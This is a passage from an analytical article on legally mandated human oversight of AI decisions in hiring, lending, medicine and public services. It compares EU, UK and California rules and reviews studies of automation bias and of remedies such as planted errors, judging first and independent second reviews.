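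The law also does not define "primarily". An employer might argue that it had no duty to corroborate a score because the score was only one of several factors. But in a case about these rules, once someone shows that the employer used such a system for the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the law. This gives employers a reason to keep records of the review.

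Employees dismissed or disciplined in this way must receive a written notice stating that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. They can request a description of their own data that the system used. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. A union agreement can waive the law if it does so explicitly and includes its own protections against algorithmic management.

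The corroboration rule does not cover hiring, so it would not help a strong applicant whom software had marked red. SB 947 leaves in place California Privacy Protection Agency rules that do cover hiring by larger businesses. Those businesses must comply by 1 January 2027. Under the agency's rules, a human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

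### What each rule assumes about the overseer

The table compares what the rules expect of overseers. Awareness here means knowing that the system can be wrong and that people tend to over-rely on it. The laws seldom specify how to prove compliance, so most of the last column lists evidence an organisation could reasonably offer.

| Rule | Awareness | Competence | Authority | Willingness | How an organisation could show compliance |
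|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Grows with AI literacy | Grows with AI literacy, with no guaranteed level | No rule | No rule | Records of training suited to each role |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Good design can keep overseers aware of automation bias | Overseers can interpret outputs if they have suitable tools and information | The system lets them override or stop it | No rule | Design documents, instructions for use, tests with users |
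| AI Act, Article 26 | No separate rule, though training could cover it | The deployer can find or train competent people | The deployer grants it | No rule, though "support" could make checking easier | Job descriptions, training records, time allowed per case, logs |
| GDPR, Article 22, with regulators' guidance | Reviewers look at all the relevant data | Reviewers can assess the decision | Reviewers can change the decision | Reviewers have a real influence on results | Records of what reviewers examined and which decisions they changed |
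| UK Data (Use and Access) Act, with ICO guidance | Reviewers weigh up the output critically | Reviewers can interpret the output | Reviewers can go against it | Reviewers take an active part in each decision | The same records, plus samples of accepted outputs |
| Platform Work Directive | Regular evaluations reveal harmful patterns | The platform provides competent, trained staff | Staff can override automated decisions | Protection from dismissal and discipline makes staff freer to act | Staffing figures, evaluations every two years, written replies to workers |
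| California's SB 947 | The reviewer checks the output against evidence | No rule | The employer cannot use an output that the reviewer finds wrong | A general ban on retaliation for using or enforcing the law | The corroborating evidence and a copy of the notice to the employee |

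## Whether mandated oversight can be made to work

An organisation can comply with most of these laws without showing that its overseers catch any errors. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, considers this a basic defect. He surveyed 41 policies on government algorithms, 23 of them laws or bills, and argued that they rely on abilities people don't have.

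### Green's argument

Some of the policies restrict decisions made "solely" by an algorithm, but Green argues that agencies can avoid these restrictions by adding a token reviewer. Others protect people's discretion to override the algorithm, but people often use that discretion badly, as when judges detain defendants whom an algorithm recommended releasing. The most demanding policies call for "meaningful" oversight, which usually includes understanding the algorithm and weighing all the relevant information. But Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong advice more, and others in which automation bias persisted after training.

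The second part of the argument is that a weak safeguard can be worse than none, because it makes a faulty system look safe to adopt. Green gives the example of a Black man whom Detroit police arrested after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the companies behind the system also blamed its operators. Yet the chief had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but they hadn't chosen the software.

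Before using an algorithm, Green argues, an agency should have to explain in writing why it suits the decision, and provide evidence that people can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. The public would then review the report, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Some uses, such as police facial recognition, would be banned. If a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, Green would let it decide mostly alone. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people would decide without it. In cases between these two, people would decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm helps.

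The Colorado child protection trial suggests that an agency can meet this kind of standard, but the trial took 16 months and its main result was only just statistically significant. A small agency could not produce evidence like that for every tool it buys.

The evidence can also go out of date when the software changes. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues for continually assessing human control, and warns that without this, oversight could make things worse for the people affected.

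### Reasons to keep people involved

One reply to Green is that people have information the system lacks, as Allegheny County's hotline workers did when they rejected some faulty scores. Green mentions the study of those workers but gives more weight to research in which people overrode algorithms badly. The Colorado trial came later and strengthens the reply, though most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm despite also having extra information.

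Another argument for oversight is that someone must be legally answerable, because nobody can hold an AI system liable. *Human oversight as means to achieve fairness in the European AI Act governance* lists this as one of three arguments, along with correcting errors and bringing empathy and context to a decision. Green objects that the answerable person is often a front-line worker with little control over the system. But that person could instead be the manager who bought the system. Accountability is a good reason to make someone responsible for a system's error rate, but a weaker reason to make a clerk approve every file.

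It may also be possible to improve poor oversight. Green calls this an open empirical question and expects some progress, but doubts that it will be enough. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge its predictions. He adds that catching every error would not justify a system that violates people's rights. That is true, but it is a reason to reject such a system regardless of who oversees it.

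Green also complained that no policy defined "meaningful" oversight. The EDPS (2025), the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions, has since defined it as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions. By that definition, a diligent overseer whose overrides make the results worse does not provide meaningful oversight.

### Recruiters and lenders with a biased AI

Researchers at the European Commission tested whether professionals would stop an AI from discriminating. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), they first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each applicant added up numbers for five minutes. Each also received a loan of 100 tokens, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back.

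The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI to predict how applicants would do. The "generic" AI took gender and nationality into account. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" AI ignored both characteristics.

Next, 1,411 HR and banking professionals each made 12 choices between two applicants. They saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and earned more if the person they chose did more sums or repaid more. About a third worked without AI, a third with the fair AI and a third with the generic one. The researchers warned those using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

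The professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one. They didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

The AI still influenced whom professionals chose. Professionals without AI tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, and the conference paper reports that professionals using the generic AI discriminated against women. The generic AI also led professionals to choose fewer Italians.

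A fuller report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), is less clear about gender. Its detailed analysis finds that the generic AI weakened the overall preference for women and the reversal occurred among male professionals. It also finds that German professionals still favoured Germans when using the fair AI, so a fair system did not guarantee fair decisions.

The professionals' choices were no more profitable with AI than without it:

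| | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens repaid by the applicants lenders chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Tokens repaid by the applicants the AI recommended | | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Sums done by the applicants recruiters chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums done by the applicants the AI recommended | | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Without AI, the professionals did about as well as random choice. The AI's lead may be exaggerated because the researchers did not test it on a separate set of applicants. By following the AI so loosely, the professionals probably made the outcome less biased than the generic AI would have alone, but they also lost most of the benefit of its predictions.

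The experiment is a hard test for human oversight because the professionals had no information about the applicants that the generic AI lacked, whereas a real recruiter can talk to a candidate or call a former employer. Still, the results show that experience in HR or banking, even with an explicit warning, is not enough to prevent discrimination.

In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals tended to put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override and feedback on whether their decisions were right. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends guidelines and data on decision-makers' performance and biases, though the experiment did not test whether either would help.

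### Choosing overseers

An employer could choose the people who are best at catching errors. Berger and colleagues found indirect support for this in five datasets where the same people judged the same cases with and without AI advice. Those who were more accurate alone were also more accurate with advice. A test of skill in the underlying job should therefore help identify good overseers, although accuracy with advice is not quite the same as catching errors.

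A direct test of error detection has to be long to be reliable. Someone who normally catches half of all errors could easily score from 30% to 70% on a test with 20 errors. An employer could use a test that short to exclude very weak candidates, but not to rank similar ones.

A questionnaire about attitudes to AI would be much quicker, but attitudes predict behaviour only weakly. Gaudeul and colleagues found no significant relationship between how much the recruiters and lenders said they had relied on the AI and how often they followed it. Job applicants would also soon work out which answers the employer wanted.

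Screening by attitude may be unfair too, because it judges people on an opinion rather than on their work. In the same study, women reported relying on the AI less than men, and rated it less fair and less accurate. If that pattern is common, hiring only people who trust AI would exclude more women, and hiring only sceptics would exclude more men.

Beck and colleagues' suggestion of mixing attitudes avoids excluding anyone, but it requires more than one person to review each output. With an AI that is wrong in 5% of cases, the trusting reviewer from the earlier example leaves 49 errors per 1,000 outputs when working alone, and the sceptical reviewer leaves 110. If both check every output and must agree to override the AI, they leave about 38. Two sceptics under the same rule would leave about 35, so the improvement comes from the second opinion rather than the mix of attitudes. These figures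 assume that the reviewers' mistakes are independent, but real colleagues often find the same cases hard.

### Planting known errors

Planted errors would train overseers and give an employer a known right answer to measure them against. *Automation bias in the AI Act* suggests that without a known right answer, expert testimony is for now the only practical way to prove that automation bias influenced a decision.

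Measuring one person this way is slow. An overseer who reviews 200 files a week, 2% of which contain planted errors, would need almost six months to see 100 files with planted errors. Even then, someone who catches half of all errors could score from about 40% to 60%. Employers would get useful results sooner for a whole team than for each member.

Planting errors to test overseers can also change what the test measures, because overseers may learn what planted errors look like. And an employer can only plant mistakes it has thought of, so a good score is weak evidence that an overseer would notice a new kind of failure.

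No published field study seems to have tested whether planting errors improves oversight of AI at work. The argument for planting them is that most other remedies are hard to evaluate without them.

### Recording a judgment first

Overseers who decide before seeing the AI's output have to look at the evidence themselves. Psychologists call this a *cognitive forcing* technique. Green lists it among the more promising ideas, citing research by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) in which such techniques improved how people worked with an algorithm.

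Having people make their own judgment before seeing the AI's did not help in a later test with a failing system. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's recommendation before the recording. The others classified the sound first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

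The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier testing. In the experiment, it was right in 90% of the first ten cases, then 60%, then 50%, and finally 0%. In the last ten cases, the picture of the heart sound also came from a different recording than the audio, as a further sign that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, when the AI was always wrong, so they missed about 42% of its errors in that block. Those who had judged first were correct 52% of the time in the last block, compared with 65% for the others. With 24 people in each group, a gap that size in one block could be due to chance, but there was no sign that judging first helped.

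The people who judged first would have done better to ignore the AI from the second block on, because their first answers did not become significantly less accurate as the AI got worse. Instead, they seem to have doubted themselves. Their confidence in their first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, perhaps because they had read that it was 96% accurate. Only six of the 48 participants said unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

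This differs from the experiments that Berger and colleagues analysed, where people who disagreed with a wrong AI usually kept their own answer. Confidence may explain the difference. Judging first protects people from a wrong AI only if they stand by their judgment, and heart sounds are hard to classify. Participants rated their own ability at 3 out of 5 on average, and few had used digital recordings before. The AI failed unusually fast and always in the same order, so the results may not apply to a system that gets worse over several months.

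Recording overseers' judgments before they see the AI's answer may help the employer more than the overseers. Suppose a physician is right 75% of the time, and the AI's mistakes are unrelated to the physician's. They will agree in 70% of cases when the AI is 90% accurate, in 50% when it is 50% accurate, and in only 25% when it is always wrong. By tracking how often they agree, a hospital could notice a failure that its physicians had missed. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to detect malfunctions. They also say that judging first takes longer but may help physicians keep their skills.

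### Keeping human and AI judgments separate

Another option is never to show the overseer the AI's output. Berger and colleagues propose a "hybrid confirmation tree", in which a person and an AI each judge the case separately. If they agree, their shared answer becomes the decision. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

If *h* is the accuracy of each person and *a* is the accuracy of the AI, and their mistakes are independent, then

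accuracy = ha + h²(1 − a) + ha(1 − h)

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where only the first person is right, and the third covers cases where only the AI is right; in both, the second person has to side with whichever is correct. If each person is 80% accurate and the AI is 90% accurate, the combined accuracy is about 93%, better than either alone. It falls to 80% if the AI is no better than a coin flip, and to 64% if the AI is always wrong.

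The researchers simulated this arrangement using the judgments in their ten datasets. In every dataset, it was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. But it was less accurate than some forms of advice with explanations on tasks where people could barely beat chance, such as spotting fake hotel reviews.

The tree was about 10 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right, but about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. With an AI that is wrong in 5% of cases, that would mean about 99 fewer wrongful overrides and six more missed errors per 1,000 cases. This is worthwhile unless a missed error is at least 16 times as bad as a wrongful override, which it could be in cancer screening.

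The tree also needs more staff, because a second person must step in whenever the first disagrees with the AI, which happened in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. Berger and colleagues suggest reserving that role for senior staff. In their simulation, people in the least accurate third gained 17 points over AI advice when someone from the most accurate third broke the ties, but lost about one point when the tiebreaker also came from the least accurate third. These figures probably overstate how much the best tiebreakers help, because the researchers seem to have ranked people on the same answers they used in the simulation.

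### Effort, caseload and penalties

Employers can also change the conditions that push overseers to accept an output. The simplest change is to make overriding an output no harder than approving it, such as by letting a recruiter send a doubtful file to a colleague with one click. Beck and colleagues' results suggest that this would reduce missed errors, but it could also add wrongful overrides. Gaudeul and colleagues found that professionals sometimes overrode the fair AI in line with their own preferences, which is a reason to review overrides.

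Smaller caseloads would give overseers time to look at the evidence. In the workshops run by Faas and colleagues, many participants tried to check every grade and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline grades. This suggests overseers need a clear strategy as well as more time, but the workshops did not compare caseloads or measure how many errors people caught.

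Checking 200 applications takes 50 minutes at 15 seconds each, and ten hours at three minutes each. An employer that bought software to save recruiters' time may not want them to spend that much of it on checking.

Overseers may also need protection from punishment for disagreeing with AI. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on research suggesting that such doctors are more likely to lose a malpractice suit. An employer cannot control a jury, but it can promise not to discipline anyone for a reasonable override. It could also guarantee that overseers will still have a job if the software improves, which might make them more willing to report its mistakes and share what they know.

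There is no good evidence yet on whether such promises reduce missed errors. The promises could protect someone who overrides carelessly, so an employer would still need to check the quality of overrides. They would also have little effect on overseers who agree with their employer's priorities, as many of the professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed seemed to.

### Sending only some cases to people

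A filter that flags doubtful outputs can help by raising the share of wrong outputs among those the overseer sees. Suppose an AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and a filter flags 200 cases that include 35 of them. The sceptical reviewer would catch about 24 or 25 of the 35, miss the other 10 or 11, and make 16 or 17 wrongful overrides. Adding the 15 errors that the filter let through leaves about 42 wrong outcomes, compared with 110 if the same person reviewed everything and 50 if nobody reviewed anything. The reviewer could also spend five times as long on each case.

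In practice the benefit would probably be smaller. Correct outputs that a filter flags tend to look odd, so a reviewer may override more of them. The filter may also miss the errors that matter most, particularly if it relies on the AI's confidence, which can be high even when the AI is wrong. A malfunction could affect the AI and the filter at once. To find out what the filter misses, the employer would have to review a random sample of the cases it lets through.

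Rejecting job applicants when no human has looked at their files also subjects the employer to the EU and UK rules on solely automated decisions.

### Building distrust into institutions

Most of these remedies assume that overseers will sometimes fail. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, bases a theory on this assumption. Overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives, so Laux argues that organisations should design their role with those weaknesses in mind. The idea comes from democratic theory, which holds that citizens can trust a government more when its institutions don't require them to take officials' good behaviour on faith.

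Laux proposes six principles for applying this to oversight. The first is justification, which in a hiring department might mean that recruiters have to be able to explain their decisions, including those where they agreed with the software. Other people could then check a sample of those explanations.

*Healthy Distrust in AI systems* argues that some distrust is a crucial part of using AI in a way that respects human autonomy. Laux instead directs the distrust at the overseers and expects the institution to make up for their mistakes. Laux's approach seems more promising than asking each worker to be more suspicious of AI, because general warnings often fail to improve people's judgment. It also doesn't depend on finding workers with exactly the right attitude.

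Mandated oversight depends on someone checking the reviewers, and that person can become careless too. A second reviewer who knows that the first has approved a file has less reason to read it closely. Having reviewers judge files separately and planting errors to see whether they catch them would help, because neither method relies on one person's opinion of another's work.

Laws could require more to make oversight effective. Laux notes that the AI Act addresses overseers' competence but gives little guidance on how to make their oversight effective. *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. For example, a software company can warn a recruiter about automation bias, but the employer decides how many files the recruiter has to review that day.
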